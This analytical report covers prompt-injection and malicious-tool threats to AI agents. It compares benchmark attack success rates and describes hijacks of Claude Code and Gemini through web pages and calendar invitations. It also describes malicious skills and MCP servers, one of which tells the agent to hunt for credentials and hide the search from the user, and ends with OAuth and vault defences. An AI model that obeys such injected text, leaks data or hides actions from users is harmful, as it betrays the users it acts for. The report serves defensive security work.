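Gray Swan built its benchmark of indirect prompt injection with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It chose attacks from its competitions that had worked against several models. An attack counts as successful if it leads the agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making an unintended payment. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By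 September, Anthropic was reporting on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and OpenAI on 1,810 attacks.

The table combines these results with Anthropic's tests of individual surfaces (settings in which an agent works). All Claude results are for models with extended thinking enabled. "Off" means without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Model and source | Surface | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
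|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, July) | Gray Swan: coding, tool use and computer use | 1, then 15 | Off | 0.2%, then 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Off | 3.70% of attempts, in 11 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Auto mode | None |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Off | 0.56% of attempts, in 13 scenarios |
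| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Probes | 0.18% of attempts, in 4 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Off | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 scenario |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Probes | 0.25% of attempts, in 1 scenario |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, September) | Gray Swan, enlarged | 1, then 15 | Off | 0.4%, then 4.8% |
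| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Gray Swan, enlarged | 1, then 15 | Off | 0.1%, then 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Off | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Auto mode | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Coding, 40 scenarios, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | Off | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios |
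| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Coding, 40 scenarios, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | Probes | 12.80% of attempts, in 36 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Off or probes | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic, July) | Gray Swan | 1, then 15 | Whatever the public service applied | 3.1%, then 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | Gray Swan, enlarged | 15 | On | 8.5% |

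Opus 5's zero in the browser attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* contrasted it with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. But the result applies only to that surface with auto mode on. Auto mode combines the probes with another classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the result is partly due to a check on actions.

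Auto mode probably did more for that result than the model's own resistance. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5, 81 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Opus 5. With auto mode on, attacks succeeded in one scenario against Opus 4.8 and in none against the other two models. Customers of Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for this test, cannot turn the probes off, so the figures without safeguards describe the models rather than the product as sold.

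A perfect score on 129 scenarios would still be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3% if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones. Attackers also look for the scenarios where the defence is weakest rather than choosing at random.

The coding results are much worse. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it got through in nearly every scenario. Anthropic considers this test far more permissive than real conditions because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked, which is a reasonable objection to reading 56.87% as a forecast. Even so, the stronger attacker beat Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts in September, so the model's July figure of 0.56% reflects the attacker used then as much as the model itself.

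### How the test conditions change the result

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the rate at which attacks succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. The benchmark had grown, and the September runs also kept misuse classifiers on. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also rose, from 20.0% in Anthropic's July report to 27.0% in OpenAI's September report. Comparing one model's July figure with another's September figure can therefore mislead. Even within one version of the benchmark, models that the competition targeted tend to do worse, because people wrote some of the attacks specifically for them. Anthropic left such models out of its September comparison.

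When a misuse classifier detects a request related to hacking, it can pass the request to the older Opus 4.8 to answer instead. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks were among these requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

That zero is encouraging, but it covers only the requests the classifier let Fable 5.1 answer, and the ones it diverted may have included the attacks most likely to work. The combined system's 56.87% matters more to the user, because a safeguard against one danger had sent requests to an older model that was more vulnerable to another. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the switch made almost no difference, with attack success rates of 0.06% through the older model and 0.07% through Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

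The number of attempts also matters. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For GPT-5.6 Sol in July, p was 3.1%, so the formula gives about 38% for 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The difference is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard. An assistant with a low average attack success rate can therefore still fail often on a particular task.

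Older results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after a hundred would have been about 99%. Newer models seem considerably harder to attack. The success rate in ten attempts fell from 33.6% to Fable 5.1's 0.7%, although this is not an exact measure of progress because the attacks and scenarios have also changed.

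The closest comparison across laboratories is between Fable 5.1, at 1.0%, and GPT-6 Astra, at 8.5%, both within 15 attempts on nearly the same number of attacks. Astra had its safeguards on, while Fable 5.1 had none specific to injection, so the setting did not favour Anthropic's model. These figures also go out of date quickly, because each new model needs its own tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

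### Attacks from outside the laboratories

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used auto mode by default for new sessions on most plans since 14 August 2026. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic's staff were confident in auto mode and that almost all of them used it. Twelve days after the change, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. In the attack, a user asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, and it ended up running the attacker's code.

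Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate, but the underlying counts are small. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main attack worked in three of five runs, and a variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, and Rehberger warned against treating the counts as a general success rate.

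Crosley compares these runs with an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, in which no injection succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode over 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Both results can be correct, because the evaluation estimated how often a particular collection of attacks works, while Rehberger set out to find an attack that works. Even a few successes show that the evaluation's zero success rate does not hold for every attack on Claude Code. Rehberger's finding is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent work unattended on a machine that holds payment credentials. Anthropic had not publicly addressed it when The Next Web published *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

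*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from another security company, PromptArmor, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. These tasks are more like the invoice case than reading a single web page is, because the assistant reads many sources before it acts. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise such failures, and laboratories have one to publicise low rates.

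### Whether screening amounts to detecting lies

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that screening has a limit that better classifiers will not remove. Early injections were often plain commands, such as an instruction to AI agents added to a Wikipedia article. As models learned to ignore these, attackers turned to social engineering, the deception that fraudsters use on people. Such messages contain no telltale phrase, so to judge them malicious, a classifier has to decide whether their claims are true, often without the information to check them.

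OpenAI gives the example of an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, but its ordinary requests were mixed with an instruction to send an employee's name and address to a purported compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might describe a new employee process.

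Judging that email correctly requires knowing whether the meeting it mentioned took place and whether the compliance system exists. The recipient would know, but a classifier that sees only the email lacks that information. The user's broad request added to the problem by giving the assistant a reason to follow up whatever the email mentioned. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions rather than broad access, which would give the assistant less reason to do so.

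The comparison with lying is persuasive for an email like this one, but it does not cover every attack. The email also mentioned the recipient's assistant and claimed that the assistant had authority to act. A classifier can look for such passages without knowing whether anything in the email is true, which may partly explain why probes cut attack success rates so sharply in Anthropic's coding tests. The same tests also support OpenAI's view, because an attacker with enough attempts still found wording that got past the probes in most scenarios.

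OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse, but it objects to relying on recognition alone. A company expects that customers will sometimes deceive its support staff, so it caps the refunds that any one employee can give. OpenAI recommends similar limits for agents, and in ChatGPT a control called Safe Url checks whether conversation data is about to be sent to a third party.

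Defenders of screening and training can reply that lower success rates make attackers work harder, even if those rates never reach zero. At Opus 5's July rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.2% per attempt, an attacker would need about 500 attempts for each success, compared with about 32 at GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually do not know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

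This reply is strongest when the attacker has only one target, since a financial controller who received 500 strange invoices would surely notice. If the attacker instead sends one email to each of many thousands of people, each recipient has much less to notice, although a mail provider may spot the repeated text. An attacker can also practise on their own account with the same assistant before approaching a victim. The expected gain matters too, since a fake invoice for $88,000 would justify far more effort than a trick that yields a marketing list.

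A lower attack success rate is worth having, especially against casual attackers, but it is a weak basis for letting an assistant make large payments unsupervised. The user needs to know how much they could lose if an attack succeeds, which the success rate does not measure.

### Text that contains no instruction

Some hostile text contains no instructions. Suppose a user asks the assistant to choose between two suppliers, and one supplier's quote includes a false claim about the other's reliability. The assistant treats the claim as information, as it should, and recommends the wrong supplier. Instruction ranking and classifiers trained to find injected commands do not help, because the quote contains no commands. Marking the quote as data does not help either, because the assistant already treats it as data.

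Protecting the assistant's conclusions from such influence is called judgement integrity, and it is a different goal from stopping the assistant from obeying strangers. A model could score perfectly on the Gray Swan benchmark and still be easy to mislead, because the benchmark counts harmful actions such as data theft and unauthorised payments. OpenAI's comparison applies fully in this case, because the quote's only flaw is that it is untrue.

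An invoice that simply states a false account number works the same way. The user asked for the payment, the invoice supplied the number, and the model copied it into the tool call. After that, the request-stage defences cannot stop a hostile plugin from replacing the number, make the payment service check who is making the request, or recover the money.

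## Connected services and third-party tools

Connected services and third-party tools expose the assistant to two separate threats. A legitimate mail service can deliver a fraudster's email, or a plugin that the user installed to read invoices can itself be malicious. Either can lead to a payment to the wrong account, but they require different defences. Checking who wrote the plugin does not protect against instructions in the email, and a model that resists every injected instruction can still call a plugin that steals data.

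### Hostile text in honest services

Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini assistants by sending hostile calendar invitations and other items, only to their own accounts. They usually triggered an attack by asking the assistant an everyday question, such as which meetings were coming up. Of the 14 outcomes their paper analyses, some affected only the calendar, such as deleting an event, but others reached different services. The assistant opened a home's windows, turned on a boiler, streamed the user's video over Zoom and sent meeting titles to an outside server.

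To rate severity, the researchers adapted a standard for the cybersecurity of cars. An outcome's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy harms. Its likelihood is the average of six scores, including the equipment, expertise and preparation time that the attacker needs. The researchers rated four outcomes critical: streaming video, opening windows, stealing emails, and a worm that spreads from mailbox to mailbox. They report that 73% of the threats rate high to critical, although their list has 10 of 14, which is 71%. These ratings are judgements rather than measured success rates. The researchers argue that their email theft makes a worm feasible, but they do not describe one that spread.

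Gemini already had a form of isolation between services. A coordinating model hands each job to a specialised agent, such as one for the calendar or one for home devices, and only the coordinator may start another agent. Each agent keeps its working text private and returns only its output. But the user had asked about meetings, so the calendar agent's output included the title of the hostile invitation, which passed to the coordinator and through it to the home devices.

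Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, removing suspicious links and adding a classifier for injected instructions. It then reran the original attacks with many variations to check the fixes. Google called the attack scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on the live product.

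The researchers also estimated that five mitigations they chose would lower every rating to medium or below. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, months of preparation and detailed knowledge of the defences. They did not test this assumption, and Gemini already had one of the five mitigations, isolation between agents, when the attacks worked.

*AgentRedBench* tests the same weakness across 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The attacks in its 215 main scenarios exploit gaps in the user's request instead of using blatant commands. In one, a user asks the assistant to update a customer record and email a summary to the account's owner, and a false notice in the record diverts the summary to an outsider. In a further 50 scenarios, the hostile text arrives through one service and causes harm in another.

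An attacking model had up to five attempts at each scenario and revised its text after each failure. Without a guard, attacks at least partly succeeded in 32% of the main scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, with six other models in between. These rates overstate the danger of a typical scenario, because the researchers selected the 215 main scenarios from 1,731 candidates for having worked, at least partly, against Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison between models is more reliable, except that this selection makes Haiku look more vulnerable relative to the others.

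When the user's request set an explicit limit, such as updating only the description in a record, attacks that tried to stretch the limit succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model. A precise request is therefore an easy defence, although it still relies on the model to respect the limit.

The researchers, who work at the software company StackOne, also trained AgentRedGuard, a small classifier that reads each service's response before the assistant does. On scenarios where an attack had already succeeded, it cut the attack success rate from 86–88% to 10–11% across three models. It raised no false alarms on 110 harmless responses, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%. The cross-service attacks succeeded in 68% of scenarios against Haiku without the classifier, and the classifier detected 88% of the texts injected in those attacks. In the main test, however,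 the researchers replayed the same attack text with the classifier switched on, so the attacker could not adapt to it.

### How harmless tools become dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An assistant with all three can read a stranger's instruction, find the user's private information and send it to the stranger. If any one is missing, this kind of theft cannot work.

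Users often assemble the trifecta without noticing. Someone might connect a mailbox so that the assistant can find invoices, and later add a tool that fetches web pages so that it can look up suppliers. The mailbox contains private data and text from strangers, and the web tool can send stolen data out in the address of a page it requests. Neither tool is malicious, and a reviewer could reasonably approve each one separately, because the danger comes from the combination, which only the user chose.

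Willison argues that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) encourages this by making it easy to mix tools from different sources. When a researcher reports a leak in a single product, the vendor can usually close the route the data took, but no vendor controls which tools a user combines. Sometimes one tool is enough, as with GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes that others could see.

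The trifecta describes data theft, so avoiding it leaves other harms possible. Opening the windows in the Gemini study required neither private data nor a way to send it out. A fake invoice that redirects a payment doesn't require them either. Avoiding the trifecta also limits what an assistant can do, because one that reads and answers email needs all three capabilities.

### Tools that are malicious themselves

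Many assistants can load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts. The model follows the instructions and the computer runs the scripts, so a malicious skill can attack through either. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with access to the user's computer, has a public marketplace for skills called ClawHub.

In early 2026, the security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, video tools and Google Workspace connectors, among other things. Most came with instructions to install an extra program first, which stole passwords, browser data and wallet contents. One skill outside the campaign posed as a weather tool and sent the assistant's stored credentials to an outside address.

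According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill, and it did not verify publishers' identities. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that once a user installs a malicious skill, it can act through accounts where the assistant is already logged in. The attacker may therefore not need to steal a password.

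Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub vary with the date and the method. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports at least 1,184 from 12 accounts by 5 February. Koi had found 824 by 16 February, when the marketplace held more than 10,700 skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 available on 20 April, or about 1%. Two publishers accounted for 88% of these, and all of their malicious skills were gone from the public registry by mid-July.

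These numbers mostly describe a few large, rather crude campaigns. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 607 of 703 malicious ClawHub skills relied on a fake prerequisite, a trick that long predates assistants. *SoK* adds that 91% of the malicious skills in ClawHavoc also contained injected instructions for the assistant, so they targeted both the person and the software. A careful attacker who published one plausible skill would be much harder to count.

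MCP servers can be malicious too. The first one Koi found in real use was postmark-mcp, a tool for sending email through the Postmark service. Its developer, who had no connection with Postmark, copied the company's code and published it under the same name. After 15 clean versions, version 1.0.16 began sending a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

Koi presented the clean versions as a period in which users came to trust the tool, but according to iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found*, the malicious code appeared only two days after the first version. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is uncertain because it rests on a guess that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) put total downloads at 1,643. The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove copies already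 installed.

MCP servers send the assistant a written description of each tool, and the assistant's software puts these descriptions in the prompt. Fogel (August 2026), of Pillar Security, reported an MCP server that offered text formatting and summaries. After a few harmless calls, the server changed the text it sent to include instructions for the assistant to look for credentials and hide the search from the user.

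### How common the problem is

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. After removing duplicates, very short skills and others they could not use, they analysed 31,132 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. The study did not include ClawHub, so this figure and the ClawHavoc counts describe different collections.

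The study uses "vulnerability" broadly, to cover deliberate theft, careless code, and risky patterns such as access to more files than a skill needs. The most common categories were ways for data to leave the machine, in 13.3% of skills, and excessive privileges, in 11.8%. Security-testing skills had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because their legitimate work looks like an attack. On hand-labelled examples, 86.7% of the skills the scanner flagged were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the false alarms and misses roughly cancel out, and about 27% of the skills are vulnerable.

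The share of deliberately harmful skills is probably much smaller. Liu and colleagues found patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent in 5.2% of skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a later study that collected 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious behaviour in only 157, or 0.16%. That study may have missed skills that showed no malicious behaviour during testing, and marketplaces may already have removed others. Even so, both figures are far below 26.1%, which suggests that most of that share reflects carelessness.

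Carelessly written skills also give content attackers a way in. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) found 41 distinct vulnerabilities in 1,587 skills from public code repositories, and independent analysts confirmed them. Five of these vulnerabilities allowed third-party text to become a standing instruction in later sessions. A stranger's web page can then direct the assistant long after the user has closed it, even though the skill's developer is honest.

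*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the source code of 14,353 MCP servers in the public registry for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. The search looked for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions, and it covered only servers whose code Kraishan could obtain. The server that Fogel described spread by another route, through proposed changes to projects on GitHub. Kraishan's result still suggests that openly malicious descriptions are rare in the official registry. Ordinary mistakes were far more common, especially letting anyone on the network use a server without logging in.

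### Which defence addresses which threat

| Defence | Hostile text in an honest service | Malicious tool |
|---|---|---|
| Review and signing | No | Yes, if the harm is visible before installation or the publisher is an impostor |
| Pinning of versions and descriptions | No | Yes, if the tool changes after approval |
| Isolation between tools | Partly: the text has less influence on other tools | Partly: the tool sees less and has less influence on other tools |
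| Sandboxing | Slightly: it limits injected commands that run code | Yes, for actions that the tool has no permission to take |
| Limiting the tools for each task | Yes: the text has fewer tools to misuse | Yes, if the task does not use the malicious tool |

Review means a marketplace or company examines a tool before users can install it. Automated scanners do most of this work because there are too many skills to read by hand, but they raise many false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. A version that used a language model did worse on both counts. At the first version's error rates, a scan of 1,000 skills, ten of them malicious, would catch about nine malicious skills and wrongly flag about 545 harmless ones.

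Some false alarms from security scanners are hard to avoid, because useful tools and malicious ones do similar things. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of research skills, gives the example of a skill that reads its own access key and contacts its own service, which scanners flag as possible theft. The paper also cites a survey in which comparing flagged skills with the rest of their code repositories cleared the great majority. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on the marketplace Skills.sh, where at least one of them flagged 19% of skills.

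Scanners also miss malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed ones in three marketplaces, including ClawHub, that already screen for them. A server that misbehaves only after several calls may pass any test that makes fewer calls.

A cryptographic signature on a tool shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. If users' software had required the Postmark tool to carry a signature from Postmark's owner, it would have rejected the impostor. But a signature does not show that the code is safe. According to Koi, the developer of postmark-mcp used his real name and had a public record of legitimate projects, so he could have signed the malicious version himself. Requiring publishers to verify their identities might have done more against ClawHavoc, because banned publishers could not simply have opened new accounts.

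Pinning protects against tools that change after approval. The assistant's software records the version, network address and description that the user approved, and asks for approval again if any of them changes. A user who had pinned a clean version of postmark-mcp would not have received the malicious one automatically, but pinning would not have protected someone who first installed version 1.0.16, which already contained the malicious code.

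Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed a description, destination or similar detail while keeping the same identifiers. In 4.2%, the server's network address had moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the registry gives users no way to tell a routine move from a takeover. It also keeps no record of tool descriptions, so the user's own software has to store and compare them.

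Pinning every detail would produce many approval requests, and users may start accepting them without reading. Refusing updates is also risky because some fix security flaws. Pinning also does little about a server that runs on someone else's computer, because the operator can change what the program does without changing its address or description.

Isolation between tools means that one tool cannot read another's data or influence how the assistant uses that other tool. It can help against both hostile calendar entries and malicious tool descriptions, since either may try to direct another tool. The Gemini study shows that isolation is difficult because useful output has to pass from one part of the assistant to another. Tool names are another problem. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* that MCP does not require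 software to tie a tool to a verified provider. When a user connects several servers, a call intended for one can run on another.

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a tool can reach only certain files, system functions and network addresses. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, for example, runs OpenClaw inside one. A sandboxed invoice reader with no network access could not send an invoice to the tool's author, even if its code tried to. But the ClawHavoc skills listed a separate program as a fake prerequisite, and a sandbox around the skill would not contain a program that the user ran outside it. Liu and colleagues also found that users typically approve a skill once, after which it can read files and open network connections without further approval. A sandbox with equally broad permissions would add little protection.

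Limiting the tools for each task reduces the damage from both threats. If the software offers the model only the mailbox and the payment service while handling an invoice, hostile text in the invoice cannot make the assistant open the windows, and a malicious weather tool never runs. Withholding web access from any task that handles private data can also break up the trifecta. The software has to choose the tools before the assistant reads the invoice, because the invoice could otherwise influence the choice. Nassi and colleagues advise users to switch off functions they do not need, but add that developers should not depend on this because most users are not security experts.

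This defence is limited because the tools a task needs can also be the dangerous ones. To pay an emailed invoice, for example, the assistant needs access to the payment service and to the mailbox, where a fraudster's text can arrive. Any further restriction has to come from rules on individual tool calls, such as limits on which accounts the assistant may pay.

### Where the coverage ends

Hostile content can get through even when all of these checks on tools work perfectly. The Gemini attacks did not depend on malicious code in Google Calendar, which is a genuine product from a known company. The calendar worked as intended and delivered an invitation exactly as its sender had written it. A mail service that removed everything a stranger might use to influence an assistant would also remove legitimate messages, such as invoices. The remaining protection comes from the model's own resistance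 to such text and from limits on what the assistant can do after reading it.

Defences against hostile text can leave an assistant exposed to malicious tools. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assessed 11 defence systems on several properties, including what it calls tool integrity, which requires that a tool do only what it declares. The six systems for general assistants do not address this property because they assume that tools behave as declared. One of the six is CaMeL, which uses only the user's request to decide which tools to call. Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with fully preventing injected text from choosing those calls, but it gives no protection if one of the chosen tools is malicious.

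The other five systems were built for OpenClaw and receive partial credit for measures such as sandboxes and skill audits. None of the 11 systems guarantees tool integrity. Qu and colleagues rated the systems on their designs, without attacking them, so the ratings show what each system is meant to cover but not how well it works. The researchers suggest running tools in a monitored environment and comparing their actual behaviour with their declared behaviour. This would catch some undeclared behaviour, but not from a tool that acts as declared until monitoring ends.

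The Postmark case shows how little an assistant may be able to see of what a tool does. The assistant could choose the right tool, address and text for an email, but the malicious code added a hidden recipient inside the tool, after any check on the assistant's call would have passed. A sandbox would have had to let the tool contact Postmark to send email, and the hidden copy could leave by the same route. Koi advised users to search their email logs for the extra address to find out whether they had been affected.

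## Tokens, keys and delegated access

To pay an invoice for a user, an assistant must give the payment service a credential showing that it may act for that user. The kind of credential determines what a thief could do with a stolen copy and how much harm the assistant itself could do if misled.

### How an assistant gets permission

The simplest credential is an API key, a long secret string that a service issues to a customer and accepts from any program that sends it. Many services also support OAuth, a protocol that lets users give a program access to their account without revealing their password.

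In the invoice task, the assistant's software opens the payment service's authorization page in the user's browser and passes it the software's identifier, the permissions it is requesting and a return address. The user logs in and approves the permissions on a consent page. The service then sends the browser to the return address with a short-lived code. The assistant's software exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

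Software on a user's own computer cannot reliably keep a permanent secret, so Zhou and colleagues stress a further protection, PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Before opening the authorization page, the software creates a one-time secret and sends only a value derived from it. It must later send the secret itself to exchange the authorization code for an access token, so someone who intercepts the code cannot use it.

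An access token carries scopes, which are the permissions the user approved, such as reading a calendar or changing it. Scopes are often much broader than the task. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) describes a travel feature that needs only flight confirmations but must request access to all of a user's email, because Gmail offers no narrower scope that fits. The paper also examines 62 apps from Google's marketplace and judges that 50 asked for more access than they needed. It infers each app's needs mainly from its description, so the exact share is uncertain, but the Gmail case shows that even a careful developer may have no better choice. Assistants have the same problem with payments, because a scope that allows payments does not restrict them to a particular invoice.

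Access tokens usually expire, often within hours. The permission behind them can last much longer, because an app may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. According to Li and colleagues, most providers withdraw an app's access only after six months without use, and a few never do. Someone who connects an assistant to pay one invoice may therefore leave it with access to the account for years.

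Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which means the service checks that the token is valid but not who is sending it. A thief who copies one from a log file has the same access as the assistant until the token expires or the user revokes it. API keys have the same weakness, and they often have no expiry date. Ganesan cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), of which 2,117 were valid.

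### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, did not require authentication because the protocol began as a way to connect tools on the user's own machine. According to Zhou and colleagues, the March 2025 version made OAuth the framework for authentication over the web and required the assistant's software to use PKCE.

The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol tied each access token to one server. The assistant's software must name the server it wants a token for, and each server must check that the tokens it receives were issued for it. According to the change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the purpose is to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. For example, a hostile weather server could not use the token it receives to access a payment server.

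In November 2025 the protocol changed how a server identifies a program that requests access. Under an older method, dynamic client registration, any program can register itself automatically. The preferred method is now for developers to publish a document at their own web address that identifies the program, and automatic registration remains mainly for compatibility. The November version also supports incremental scope consent, in which a server requests further permissions when a task needs them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A user can then let the assistant read invoices without also approving payments at the start.

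The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026, and the protocol's blog lists "authorization hardening" among its features. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), this version also removes sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, a reference that the assistant sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The model writes those arguments, so hostile text could influence which handle it sends. The server should therefore check the handle against the user named by the token, and not accept the handle itself as proof of who is calling.

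An assistant that follows these rules still holds credentials worth stealing. Ganesan points out that MCP authorization provides bearer tokens by default and does not specify where the assistant's software should keep its keys.

### How remote servers check their callers

To measure what MCP servers do in practice, Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected systems and contacted all 28,715 candidate addresses they found. Of these, 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

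Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Another 2,312 (29.00%) relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Most of the open servers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, so the 40.55% overstates how much private data is exposed. However, one mistakenly exposed a company's customer database of more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

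The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one. They report 325 flaws in total, although their figures for the nine types of flaw add up to 335. On 114 servers, an anonymous program could register with any return address, so a user's approval could send the authorization code to a stranger. On 81, a program could omit or weaken PKCE because the server did not enforce it, even though the protocol requires it. On 72, the consent page did not show where the authorization code would go. Some combinations of flaws would let an attacker take over the account a user linked to the server. Nine of the vulnerabilities now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

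These 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers and far from a random sample. The researchers tested only servers that support automatic registration, and that feature is the source of the most common flaw. They had to leave out 316 servers because of strict enterprise access controls, and those may well be better protected. The results show that serious mistakes are common among servers open to the public, but they don't give a failure rate for all servers that use OAuth.

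Automatic registration is popular because a server may have to work with desktop applications, code editors and cloud-hosted agents that its operator has never heard of, and registering each one by hand would be slow. Zhou and colleagues recommend restricting the return addresses that programs can register and refusing any request without PKCE. The operator has to make both changes, so a user who connects an assistant to a badly configured server can do little beyond reading the consent page carefully.

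### A vault outside the model's view

A user who finds OAuth inconvenient may simply paste an API key into the chat. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, trace what can follow in five stages:

1. **Introduction:** a secret enters a message, a prompt template or a configuration file.
2. **Propagation:** the system copies it into the conversation history, logs, memory and generated code.
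3. **Trigger:** an injected instruction or an ordinary model error leads the assistant to reveal or misuse it.
4. **Execution:** the credential authorises a harmful act, such as deleting data.
5. **Persistence:** a long-lived token keeps working for the attacker outside the original conversation.

A credential vault is meant to prevent keys from leaking through the model. The vault stores each credential with the address of the service it belongs to, in a record called a connector. The assistant's code receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to that service, trusted software outside the code's reach adds the credential on the way. The model can use the account without the key appearing in its prompt, so it has no key to reveal in response to an injected instruction.

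All of the researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault they tested. On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments with 16 probes, and every probe gave the result they had set as expected in advance. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that made it held no credential. Searches of the code's settings and the usual storage locations found no secret. The researchers also sent requests to three websites that repeat whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the credential.

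A vault can store a key safely but still use it incorrectly. One connector did not work at all because the vault put the key for an economic data service in a request header, while the service required it in the URL. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored functionality separately from security.

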